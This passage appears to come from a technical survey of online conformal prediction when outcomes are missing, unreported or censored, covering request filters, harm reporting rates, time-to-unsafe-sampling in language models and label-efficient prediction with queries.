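*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the average and the released cases in medical data. Li and colleagues studied 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. Their system built a conformal prediction set with a 90% coverage target for each patient, and released the patient without human review if the set contained only survival. They knew every outcome, so they could count the deaths among released patients.

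With unadjusted risk scores, the system sent every patient to review. Adjusting the scores to the lower death rate in this group cut the review rate to 42.5%, while coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. These figures are averages over 200 random splits of one small dataset, and with a second risk model the adjustment made almost no difference.

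Coverage could stay high because only a minority of patients died. If a share q of patients die and the overall miss rate is at most α, the miss rate among those who die can be as high as α/q. For α = 10% and q = 22.8%, this is 44%. Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors cut the share of dying patients who were released to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. At a 10% target, the system needs at least nine deaths in the calibration data before it can release anyone, but the calibration sets contained about seven on average.

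### A target for the released cases alone

The harmful share of released requests is the selective risk, and an update can aim at it directly by moving only after a release. Let rel(t) be 1 if the filter released request t, and harm(t) be 1 if the request was harmful:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η × rel(t) × (harm(t) − α).

The earlier argument still applies, with the number of releases N in place of T. Selective risk is at most α + (1 + η)/(ηN). After 10,000 releases the bound is again 2.2%, and the average no longer includes blocked requests.

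However, N may stop growing. In the stream with uninformative scores, a filter that starts at r = 0.5 exceeds r = 1 after about 11 harmful releases. It then blocks everything, so r never changes again and the selective risk stays near 40%. The filter keeps blocking even if the attack ends and all later requests are harmless. ExAUL, which also targets selective risk, avoids this by drawing its threshold at random.

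The update for total harm does eventually let requests through again. While everything is blocked, its loss is 0 in each round, so r falls by ηα = 0.001 per round and takes 500 rounds to fall by 0.5. The update uses no information about the blocked requests, so r falls just as quickly if all of them are harmful. In that case, the update lets one through about every 50 rounds, which is the allowed rate of 2%.

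Offline methods can give a guarantee for selected cases, but they need the missing labels. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the most promising-looking prediction sets were wrong, although the nominal miss rate over all candidates was 1%. Its method computes the threshold only from past cases that the selection rule would also have picked in the new case's place, and it requires a label for every calibration case. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) handles cases that arrive one at a time, but assumes that all earlier labels are available.

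For a fixed cutoff on the risk score, Jin and Ren's method needs labels only from the earlier releases, and these are available. The needed labels are also available if the operator considers a stricter cutoff, because the filter released every request that would still pass, but not if the operator considers a looser one.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the filter keeps r at 0.95, and 10,000 requests arrive with evenly spread scores. It releases the 500 requests with scores up to 0.05, and 200 of them turn out to be harmful. The service would have the same 10,000 scores, 10,000 decisions and 500 outcomes on record whether the 9,500 blocked requests were all harmless or all harmful.

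Any rule that adjusts the threshold using only these records must therefore do the same thing in both worlds. Opening the filter completely would release 9,500 more requests, all harmless in the first world and all harmful in the second. Even moving the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.06 would release about 100 more, and any number of them, from none to all, could be harmful. The records are enough to calculate the service's average harm (2%) and selective risk (40%), but the harmful share of all requests could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

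The economist Charles Manski derived this range for data with selective outcomes in 1989. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, applied it to each round of online prediction. If p is the chance that an outcome arrives and m is the miss rate when it does, the true miss rate lies between

pm and pm + (1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and m = 0.4, this gives the same 2% to 97%.

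To prove that no analysis of the data can narrow the range, Tu and Giesecke constructed a family of worlds, one for each number θ between 0 and 1. Each round has four possible results:

- with probability pm, the set misses and the outcome arrives;
- with probability p(1 − m), the set contains the truth and the outcome arrives;
- with probability (1 − p)θ, the set misses and the outcome never arrives;
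- with probability (1 − p)(1 − θ), the set contains the truth and the outcome never arrives.

The records look the same for every θ, because θ only sets the miss rate in rounds whose outcomes never arrive. The true miss rate is pm + (1 − p)θ, which can be anywhere from pm to pm + (1 − p) as θ goes from 0 to 1. A longer run does not narrow this range, because the construction can be repeated in each round.

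The theorem excludes empty sets and sets that contain every answer, because whether they contain the true answer is known without observing the outcome. It also doesn't apply to the loss on a blocked request, which is known without an outcome because a request that was never sent cannot have caused harm.

The true miss rate can also remain uncertain when every outcome has some chance of arriving. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, every outcome in the family has at least a 9% chance of arriving, but the true miss rate can be anywhere from 5% to 55%. To correct for the missing outcomes, an analyst must know how the chance of arrival differs between hits and misses, or assume that it is the same for both.

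### Forecasts with outcomes from similar cases

Tu and Giesecke's own method relies on such assumptions. It predicts one unit's outcome, such as a household's electricity use, when the outcomes of many similar units are already available. The threshold is a quantile of the other units' scores in the same round, with more weight on units whose past inputs resemble the target's. The method adjusts the quantile level using the 2021 update when the target's outcome arrives, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

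If every outcome arrives with the same probability p, regardless of what it is, the expected miss rate converges to the target. Tu and Giesecke cap the threshold at the largest score among the other units to keep the sets finite. A capped set can miss, so they must also assume that the target's score exceeds all the others with a probability below α, by some margin ζ. The expected miss rate is then at most

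α + (α + η(1 − α) + η/(8ζ)) / (pηT).

With their settings of α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a margin near 0.1, p = 0.2 and 600 rounds, this allows a miss rate of 20%. Their measured miss rates were much lower.

They also tested cases where the chance of arrival depends on the outcome. They ranked the rounds by average forecast error over all target units. In one version, the probability of revealing a round's outcomes rose from about 12% for the round with the lowest error to 88% for the round with the highest. In the other, it fell from 88% to 12%. About half of the outcomes arrived in each version.

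The table gives coverage on the worst-covered tenth of target units, with a target of 90%.

| Data | No target outcomes | Easy rounds revealed more often | Hard rounds revealed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly US share returns | 77.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Daily retail sales | 69.7% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Half-hourly household electricity use | 76.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

Average coverage stayed between 91.5% and 92.5% in all six tests, although the theory would have allowed it to fall to 45% with half of the outcomes missing. Biased feedback did little harm in these tests and was far better than no feedback.

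The tests are still much milder than a filter that blocks cases. Even in the least visible rounds, the target's outcome had a 12% chance of being revealed. The other units' outcomes arrived in every round, and their errors probably grew in the same hard rounds, which would have widened the target's intervals even without feedback on the target. An ordinary conformal threshold computed only from the other units already had average coverage of just over 90%.

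Outcomes from apparently similar cases can replace missing ones only if the cases really are similar, and no one can confirm this from the data. Tu and Giesecke constructed two worlds whose records are identical up to the moment of prediction, even if every past outcome has arrived. Their method never misses in one world and misses half the time in the other. A lender makes a similar assumption when it uses the repayments of accepted applicants to judge rejected ones.

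### When blocking depends only on recorded inputs

The prospects are better if a case's chance of release depends only on its recorded inputs x. Released and blocked cases with the same inputs then have the same harm rate. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random, even though the chance of release may vary greatly with x.

There are two classical ways to use this. One is inverse probability weighting with an estimated chance of release p(x). For conformal prediction, this means taking a weighted quantile of the observed scores. The other is to fit a model h(x) of the harm rate on the released cases and apply it to the blocked ones. Each approach fails if its model is wrong.

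A doubly robust estimate starts from the predicted harm h(x) for every case and adds a correction of (harm − h(x))/p(x) for each released case, where p(x) is the probability of release. Suppose the service releases 500 of 1,000 similar requests at random, and 100 of those released are harmful, so the true rate is 20%.

| Assumed harm rate h | Assumed chance of release p | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
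| 10% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 10% + (100 − 50)/(0.5 × 1,000) = 20% |
| 20% (right) | 80% (wrong) | 20% + (100 − 100)/(0.8 × 1,000) = 20% |
| 10% (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 10% + (100 − 50)/(0.8 × 1,000) = 16.25% |

The 3.75-point error in the last row is the product of the two models' errors, 10 points in the harm rate and a relative error of 0.375 in the weights. Two moderately good models can therefore give a very good estimate.

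*Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) extended this to data that go missing in several stages, as when patients drop out between clinic visits. The main error is then a sum of such products, one for each stage, and it vanishes if, at each stage, at least one of the two models is right. With three stages, eight combinations of correct models suffice.

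Ordinary conformal risk control requires the risk estimate to move in only one direction as the threshold becomes more cautious, and an estimate of this type may not. To ensure that it does, Paul and colleagues first estimate the threshold on separate data and hold the model-based terms fixed at that value. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning*, instead combine several candidate models of each kind and choose weights for the observed scores that balance all the models at once. With enough data, their intervals reach the target coverage if any one candidate is correct.

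All of these are offline methods for a batch of data from one stable source. They lack the worst-case guarantee of the online update, and they do not help if reviewers acted on information that is missing from the records. Paul and colleagues exclude that case because the data generally do not determine the answer without further assumptions.

### Why a fixed cutoff defeats the correction

These methods cannot weight cases above a filter's cutoff, because the chance of release there is exactly zero and the weight 1/p(x) is undefined. This is true even though the filter's decision depends only on the risk score, which the service has on record.

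The doubly robust estimate fails too. For blocked requests it has no correction term, so it relies on h(x) alone, a model fitted entirely on requests with lower scores. If the filter releases scores up to 0.3, the service can check the harm rate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It may find a smooth trend and extend it to 0.8, but it has no outcomes above 0.3 with which to check whether the trend continues. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) likewise argues that standard corrections for selection often do not work on selective labels, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

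A moving threshold helps only a little. A request with a score of 0.6 may have passed last month, when the filter was more permissive, but its outcome is informative about requests now blocked at that score only if the harm rate there has not changed since. An attacker who adapts to the filter would deliberately change that rate.

A system must therefore randomly let through some of the cases it would otherwise block. Corbin and colleagues tested this on laboratory orders at Stanford. They trained three models to predict whether a blood test (hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would come back abnormal. When a model predicted a result with near certainty, the system would advise the doctor not to order the test. If the doctor complied, no result arrived, so outcomes were missing for the cases that the model predicted best.

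Corbin and colleagues simulated this on 10,000 past orders for each test and assumed that doctors followed every alert. The models' AUROC on the remaining results was up to 20% too low, low enough that a hospital might scrap a working system. They then withheld 5% of the alerts at random and gave each result obtained this way a weight of 20. On average, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold they tried, but it became noisier as they withheld fewer alerts.

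Doctors sometimes override an alert, probably because of something about the patient that isn't in the records, so the results from overridden alerts are a biased sample. Random withholding also avoids this bias. Corbin and colleagues discard the results from overridden alerts and keep only those from alerts withheld at random, with a probability the hospital set.

Suppose the service in the request-filter example releases 1% of the requests it would otherwise block, or about 95 of the 9,500. All 95 would be harmless in the first world and harmful in the second, so the service can now tell which world it is in. If 19 of the 95 are harmful, the estimated harm rate among blocked requests is 20%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That estimate is accurate enough to rule out releasing everything, but not to choose a precise cutoff, because only one or two of the 95 have scores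 between 0.05 and 0.06.

These releases can cause harm even when r is above 1, so the earlier proof no longer works as it stands. Tu and Giesecke's argument for capped sets fills the gap. If the random release rate ε is below α, the threshold still falls on average whenever it is above 1, even if every request is harmful. Expected average harm is then at most

α + (1 + η + η/(8(α − ε))) / (ηT).

For ε = 1% and the earlier settings, the bound rises only from 2.2% to 2.3%. With ε above 2%, the random releases alone would exceed the target if an attacker sent only harmful requests.

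The service can avoid this harm if a human reviewer labels the random sample instead of releasing it. Skalse and colleagues' work on random queries extends this idea. But this works only if the reviewer can tell from the request whether it is harmful. In lending, for example, a reviewer can't tell from an application whether the rejected applicant would have repaid.

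## 2021 to 2026: failures reported only after harm

Even when their system releases a case, many operators learn the outcome only if the case causes harm and somebody reports it, as doctors report the side effects of medicines. If no report arrives, the case may have been safe, it may have caused harm that nobody reported, or it may yet cause harm.

### Silence counted as success

The simplest rule treats silence as success. Let rep(t) be 1 if someone reports harm from round t and 0 otherwise, and suppose for now that reports arrive at once:

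r(t+1) = r(t) + η(rep(t) − α).

A report occurs only after harm, so the request filter's bound on average harm also applies to the share of rounds with a report, which is at most α + (B + η)/(ηT).

This bound covers only reported harm. If a fraction ρ of harms leads to a report and m is the true harm rate, the reported rate is ρm. The update settles where ρm = α, so

m = α/ρ.

For α = 1% and ρ = 0.4, the operator sees the target harm rate of 1%, but the true rate is 2.5%. Running the system longer does not close this gap. The true rate stays below 2.5% only if it would be below 2.5% even with no caution.

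The correction is to count each report as 1/ρ harms:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(rep(t)/ρ − α).

With ρ = 0.4, each report counts as 2.5 harms, and the true rate returns to 1% on average. Lowering the target to ρα = 0.4% and raising the step to η/ρ in the plain update gives the same rule.

If the operator believes the fraction is ρ′ when it is actually ρ, the true rate settles at αρ′/ρ. With α = 1%, believing 0.8 when the fraction is 0.4 leaves the true rate at 2%. The error persists because every round without a report lowers the threshold, whereas a constant error of this kind does no lasting damage when outcomes are revealed at random.

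The number of harms varies by chance even if the operator knows ρ. With 100 harms in 10,000 rounds, the number of reports divided by 0.4 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6/0.4), or about 12, around the number of harms. Ignoring slack in the bound, a typical run therefore has between 88 and 112 harms.

### Estimates of the reporting rate

Hospitals are one of the few places where anyone has measured ρ. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and asked hospitals whether they had recorded the harm it found. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the hospitals' replies covered 266 harm events. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and for another 16% the answer was unclear, so ρ was between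 35% and 51%.

Hospitals send fewer reports to outside agencies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counts 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals reported five. A regulator whose only feedback was these mandatory reports would have a ρ of about 2%.

The reporting rate can also change. HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reporting captured 14% of harm events. This figure is not strictly comparable with the later 50%, which also counts other surveillance systems. An operator who assumed 50% when the rate was 14% would end up with 3.6 times the harm it had accepted.

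Staff often left events unreported because they did not regard them as harm, or because recording them was not standard practice. The chance of a report therefore depends on the kind of harm, and the same is probably true of AI systems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing emotional dependency rarely produce a single event to report.

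Suppose people report 80% of sudden harms and 10% of slow ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall reporting rate ρ is 0.45. If slow harms later make up four fifths of the total, ρ falls to 0.24. An operator who aims for a true harm rate of 1% but still divides the reported rate by 0.45 then has a true rate of 1.9%. The threshold itself can cause this shift if it blocks sudden harms more effectively than slow ones.

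No reliable estimate of ρ exists for AI incidents in general. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen. It also counts a malware campaign as one record, regardless of the number of victims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

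An operator can estimate ρ by auditing a random sample of cases, but a precise estimate requires many audits when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, auditing 1,000 cases would yield about ten harms. If four of those had been reported, the estimate would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.15.

Duplicate reports offer a cheaper way to estimate what share of incidents get reported. If people report each incident independently and at a constant rate, with an average of 0.5 reports per incident, 39% of incidents get at least one report. Those incidents have 1.27 reports each on average, and the operator can observe this average and calculate the 39% from it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicates in a similar way to study reports from New York residents to the city's parks department. The method fails if one resident keeps reporting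 the same problem, so the study removes duplicates with matching names, phone numbers or email addresses.

A third approach compares several reporting systems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses which systems recorded each incident to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded. In the simplest version, one database holds 60 incidents, another holds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first database therefore holds 60% of the incidents in the second. If the databases are independent, it also holds 60% of all incidents, so the estimated total is 100. The two databases together hold 80, which leaves an estimated 20 that neither recorded.

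But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that two leading public databases of AI incidents probably draw on many of the same sources. Shared sources increase the overlap and make the coverage look better than it is. If there were 200 incidents in the example, the databases would hold 40% of them rather than the estimated 80%. This error leaves the true harm rate at 2%.

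### Flips in one direction

A missing report is a special case of wrong feedback. Wang and colleagues model wrong feedback as an arbitrary sequence of flips, in which some hits reach the system as misses and some misses as hits. Let F be the number of false alarms (hits reported as misses) and U the number of unreported misses. They prove that the gap between the miss rate and α is at most

(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − U|/T + max(αU, (1 − α)F)/T.

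The first term is the ordinary bound. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of error, which cancel if they are equally common. The third allows for a threshold that drifts beyond its normal range because false reports keep pushing it the wrong way.

With incident reports and no false alarms, F is zero. The upper limit on the threshold is then the same as with perfect feedback, so for excess harm the third term drops out:

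m − α ≤ (B + η)/(ηT) + U/T.

If a share 1 − ρ of harms goes unreported, U/T equals (1 − ρ)m, and rearranging gives m ≤ (α + (B + η)/(ηT))/ρ. This is the α/ρ rule as a bound that holds for any data. Using it requires knowing ρ, since U does not appear in the records.

Wang and colleagues' first remedy, which overrides the feedback when the set is full or empty, does little against missing reports. At full caution, the lack of a report already correctly indicates that no harm occurred. At the other extreme, the outcome is uncertain because a request filter that releases everything may still cause no harm. Between these extremes, the method still takes the lack of a report to mean that no harm occurred.

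Their second remedy, active compensation, also corrects the feedback in the normal range. If each report flips with probability p in either direction, the update replaces the reported miss with

(reported miss − p)/(1 − 2p).

For p = 0.05, a reported miss counts as 1.056 and a reported hit as −0.056, and the average equals the true value. More generally, if a hit is reported as a miss with probability f and a miss is reported correctly with probability ρ, the unbiased value is (report − f)/(ρ − f). When f = 0, this reduces to dividing the report by ρ.

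To learn p, the method deliberately returns some full sets, which always contain the outcome, and some empty sets, which never do, then checks whether the feedback is correct. A fraction 1 − α of these sets are full and α are empty, so the test rounds nearly meet the miss target by themselves. In an image-classification test with α = 0.1, Wang and colleagues returned 45 full sets and 5 empty ones in the first 50 rounds. Only the empty sets reveal anything about missing reports. With incidents, the equivalent would be to cause harm on purpose and wait for a report, so an operator needs audits instead.

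The classification test used 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and averaged results over 10,000 trials. As p rose, the ordinary update's coverage approached 100%. Ignoring feedback outside the normal range made the prediction sets smaller, but coverage stayed too high. Active compensation kept coverage close to 90% at every p tested, and estimating p worked almost as well as knowing it.

In a second experiment, a model predicted the aesthetic ratings of 15,557 photographs. Half of the feedback was wrong, and the errors came in long runs. The method tested the feedback at the start of each block of rounds and assumed that it would stay right or wrong until the next test. This worked when tests were frequent compared with the length of the runs. When tests were rarer, their results became outdated and coverage rose above the target. Very frequent testing had a different drawback, because most tests return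 a full set.

In both experiments, the ordinary update became too cautious. Hits outnumber misses, so flipping both kinds of report at the same rate produces mostly false alarms. Unreported misses make a system too bold instead, but neither experiment tested that case.

*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a related error, in which a random label replaces the true one with a known probability ε. The method subtracts the misses that random labels would cause and divides the result by 1 − ε. On ImageNet, with 15% noise and a 90% coverage target, this cut the coverage gap from 8.4 to 0.2 percentage points and the average set size from 171 labels to 13. Like the division by ρ, the correction requires the error rate.

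### Failures that lie ahead

Silence can also mean that harm has not happened yet. Statisticians call such a case censored, because observation stopped before the event. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, used conformal prediction to put a lower bound on the time to an event. If E is the time to the event and x describes the case, the bound L(x) satisfies

P(E ≥ L(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

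At a 99% target, at least 99% of future cases from the same population should last at least as long as their own bounds.

Treating the end of observation as the event also gives a valid lower bound, but it can be far too low. Suppose events happen at a rate of one per year, and observation ends at random at a rate of nine per year. The best 90% lower bound on the time to the event is 38 days, while the bound on the time to whichever comes first is about 4 days. Candès and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this problem without some knowledge of why observation stops.

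Their method uses that knowledge in three steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, for example 14 days, and keep only the cases in which observation could have lasted that long. For each of them, the analyst knows whether the event happened within 14 days, and when.
2. Weight each remaining case by one over the probability that a case like it would have been observable for 14 days.
3. Compute an ordinary conformal bound from the weighted cases. The result can never exceed 14 days.

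The key assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded inputs, the time at which observation could end is unrelated to the time of the event. A fixed closing date for a study usually satisfies this, but patients who leave because they are getting worse violate it. Candès and colleagues suggest counting these departures as events, which keeps the bound valid but lowers it. The closing date must then be unrelated to both events and departures, which can fail if a new treatment appears during the study.

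The method was applied to 14,861 people in the UK Biobank database who had tested positive for COVID-19, of whom 484 had died of it by the closing date. The target coverage was 99% and the cutoff was 14 days. True coverage was unknown because most patients were still alive, but the data gave upper and lower limits for it, which were very close together and both near 99%.

*Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the cutoff vary with the case, so that easily observed cases can have higher bounds. Coverage is close to the target if the analyst models either the end of observation or the event times well.

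Dropping unresolved cases without reweighting the rest can push coverage below or above its target. In *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, Yang and Zhao (2026) simulated predictions of whether a failure would occur by a fixed date and from which cause. With a 90% target, unweighted sets covered 87.2% of outcomes when 22% of cases were free of failure at that date, and more than 90% when 54% were. The right weights brought coverage close to the target. When the end of observation depended on the inputs, sets built with weights that ignored this dependence covered only 82.9% in one simulation.

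These methods account for future harm but not for unreported harm. An unreported failure looks like a case that is still safe. If people report 40% of failures, a bound meant to fall after the failure in 1% of cases will do so in 2.5%. Slow reporting causes a similar confusion, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that incidents can take months to enter a public AI database.

### Samples until an unsafe answer

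A language model may answer a prompt safely many times before it produces something toxic. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of samples up to the first unsafe answer as a survival time. This time is censored if the sampling budget runs out before an unsafe answer appears.

Rare failures need this treatment because a few samples usually can't separate very different risks. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe answer each time, ten samples will almost certainly all be safe, but they will usually all be safe at a 1% chance too. The 90% lower bound on the number of samples before the first unsafe answer would be about 105,000 for the first prompt and about ten for the second.

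Because the experimenters decide when to stop sampling, they can make the censoring assumption hold by fixing the number of samples for each prompt before they see any answers. A model first estimates how many samples each prompt is likely to need, up to a cap. The method then draws that many samples with a chosen probability and otherwise draws none. It weights each sampled prompt by one over that probability.

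The method chooses the probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. As long as no probability reaches 1, the best probability for each prompt is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples it needs. A prompt that needs 400 samples then gets half the probability of one that needs 100. Dividing the budget equally among prompts would give it only a quarter of the probability, and a larger weight.

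The guarantee depends on the largest weight w and the number n of calibration prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2w² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n).

For n = 19,900, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this is 87% if w is 1 but only 72% if w is 10.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence beginnings for measuring toxic output. They used a fifth of the prompts for calibration and another fifth for testing. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier labelled each one as toxic or not.

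The uncalibrated model's bounds were too low. A simple scheme that stopped sampling at a random point, regardless of the prompt, gave unstable and invalid bounds when the budget was small. The optimised scheme stayed close to the 90% target with little variation across five runs, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. Its cap was below 2,400 samples, so it could not certify the 105,000 safe samples appropriate for a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output per sample.

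The 90% guarantee holds on average across prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts an operator picks out because they have the highest bounds. It also relies on the classifier's definition of toxicity and requires that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

All of these survival methods are calibrated on a fixed batch of data, not online. The method in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) updates its predictions as a patient's history grows, but it also computes the threshold from a fixed calibration set. Davidov and colleagues leave recalibration under changing prompts to future work. None of these methods has the 2021 update's guarantee for arbitrary data.

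### When harm is rare

The 2021 guarantee itself becomes weak when the target is very low. With α = 0.001, η = 0.01 and B = 1, the slack is

(B + η)/(ηT) = 101/T.

The slack takes 101,000 rounds to fall to 0.001, the size of the target. Over those rounds, the guarantee permits about 200 harms, 101 from the target and 101 from the slack. If people report only 40% of harms and the operator does not correct for this, the guarantee permits about 500.

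With η = 0.1, the slack is 11 harms instead of 101, but each harm raises the threshold by 0.1. At this target, it takes 999 harmless rounds to reverse that increase, whatever the step size, so a single harm makes the system much more cautious for a long time.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence at such low harm rates. If harms are independent and people report all of them, it takes about 3,000 rounds without a report to rule out a harm rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If people report 40% of harms, it takes about 7,500 rounds.

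Most of the slack comes from the starting threshold. If a system starts at r = 0, it may take about 100 harms to raise the threshold to 1. If it starts at r = 1, the threshold has almost no room to rise, and the total is at most αT + 1. After 101,000 rounds, this allows 101 harms instead of about 200. If the system counts reports instead of harms, the same limit applies to reports. With 40% of harms reported and no correction for the rest, about 250 harms could occur within that limit.

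The drawback is that the system stays too cautious for a long time. Each harmless round lowers the threshold by only ηα = 0.00001, so if the right threshold is 0.5, the system needs 50,000 harmless rounds to reach it. A request filter with evenly spread risk scores would release about 12,500 requests in that time, compared with 25,000 at the right threshold.

Each 0.1 reduction in the starting threshold shortens the wait by 10,000 rounds and raises the number of harms the guarantee allows by 10. The ratio is always 1/α rounds per additional harm allowed, or 1,000 here, regardless of the step size.

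## August 2026: labels obtained only by declining to predict

A service that screens prompts for a language model can let a small classifier decide most cases and pass the rest to a human reviewer or a stronger model. That reviewer or model then supplies the right label. Nobody checks the prompts the classifier handles alone, and its errors on them go unreported if they cause no visible harm.

Skalse and colleagues studied conformal prediction in a setting where, in each round, the system sees an input and either issues a prediction set or queries the label. It sees the label only when it queries, so it never learns whether a set it issued contained the right answer.

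*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) treats declining as a call for more processing, as when a smart speaker sends a hard request to a large model on a server. The server's answer then serves as the label. In the model of Cortes and colleagues, by contrast, the user receives the refusal and no label follows, as with a chatbot that gets ratings only for the questions it answers.

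Other work has the same pattern. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies an agent that starts without training data and decides in each round whether to call an expert. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns whether a language model's answer was right only if it sends the answer to an expert for review instead of accepting it, and the experts' queue limits the number of reviews.

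### Label-efficient prediction

The mathematics comes from label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed. A forecaster predicts in every round but sees the outcome only if it queries it, and it can query only occasionally. In *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004), the forecaster queries at random and weights each observed outcome by the inverse of the query probability.

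With K options and m queries over T rounds, regret grows like T√(ln K / m). For 32 options, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, this expression is about 18,600, or 0.019 per round. The journal version, *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (2005), gives matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of queries. It also proves that regret per round can approach zero even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of T.

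In that problem, the forecaster guesses even when it asks, so a query adds nothing to its regret. For Skalse and colleagues, a query takes the place of a prediction and forfeits the round. The total cost is then roughly

T√(ln K / m) + m.

More queries shrink the first term and increase the second. The two terms balance when m is of order T^(2/3), and their total is then also of order T^(2/3).

### Why no algorithm beats T^(2/3)

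The proof that this rate is the best possible uses partial monitoring, a framework for games in which the learner may not see its own losses. Two tables, both known to the learner, define a game. One gives the loss for each action and outcome, and the other gives what the learner observes. An adversary has chosen the outcomes in secret. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes. In each game, the best achievable worst-case regret is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to logarithms.

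One example is a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1 and "don't know" incurs a loss of c, but only "don't know" reveals whether the message was spam.

| Cost of "don't know" | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| Above 0 and at most 1/2 | √T |
| Above 1/2 | T^(2/3) |
| Action not available | T |

The cutoff is 1/2 because the filter most needs information when spam and other mail are about equally common. Either guess then has an average loss of about 1/2, so requesting a label adds no loss if c is 1/2 or less. If c is higher, every request adds some loss, even when the two are equally common.

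In Skalse and colleagues' game, a query earns no reward, while a set containing every label always earns some. Querying is therefore never the best action, but it is the only source of information, so the game belongs to the class with regret of order T^(2/3). Alon and colleagues had found the same rate for feedback graphs in which only a bad action is informative.

The limit depends on how one counts errors. Gangrade and colleagues counted mistakes and abstentions separately. They compared their learner with the classifier that abstains least often among those on a given list that never err. A single observed mistake then rules out a classifier. If the learner abstains at random with probability p, it catches a faulty classifier after about 1/p mistakes but makes pT extra abstentions.

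This is the same trade-off as in apple tasting. With N classifiers and p = √(N/T), extra abstentions and mistakes both grow like √(NT), up to logarithms, but the constants are large. For ten classifiers and a million cases, the bounds at 95% confidence are about 3,300 extra abstentions and 170,000 mistakes.

A conformal threshold is allowed to miss some of the time, so one miss does not disqualify it. The system has to estimate its miss rate, which takes more queries.

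### The algorithm

Skalse and colleagues call their method online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ). A label's score is the gap between its probability and that of the most likely label. For the earlier photograph (fox 70%, dog 20%, cat 10%), the scores are now 0, 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold r of 0 gives a set containing only the fox, and r = 1 always gives every label. No threshold between 0 and 1 gives an empty set.

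The system chooses from a grid of K thresholds that includes 0 and 1. Each threshold has a reward R(r) in each round:

- 1 − (1 − β)r if its set contains the right label;
- 0 if its set misses.

The user picks β between 0 and 1. If the prediction sets from a tight and a loose threshold both contain the label, the tight threshold gets the higher reward. The full set always gets a reward of β, and a query gets 0.

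The system keeps a running total G(r) for each threshold, starting at zero. Each round goes as follows:

1. Query with probability ε = T^(−1/3), whatever the input.
2. After a query, read the label, work out the reward that each threshold would have earned, and add 1 − (1 − R(r))/ε to its total.
3. Without a query, draw a threshold with probability proportional to exp(ηG(r)), issue its set, and add 1 to every total.

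The step size η is √(ln K) / T^(2/3). On average, each total grows by

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R(r))/ε) = R(r)

per round, so G(r) is an unbiased estimate of what threshold r would have earned over all rounds so far. This is inverse probability weighting applied to the lost reward, 1 − R(r). Weighting the lost reward keeps every increment at or below 1, which the regret proof requires.

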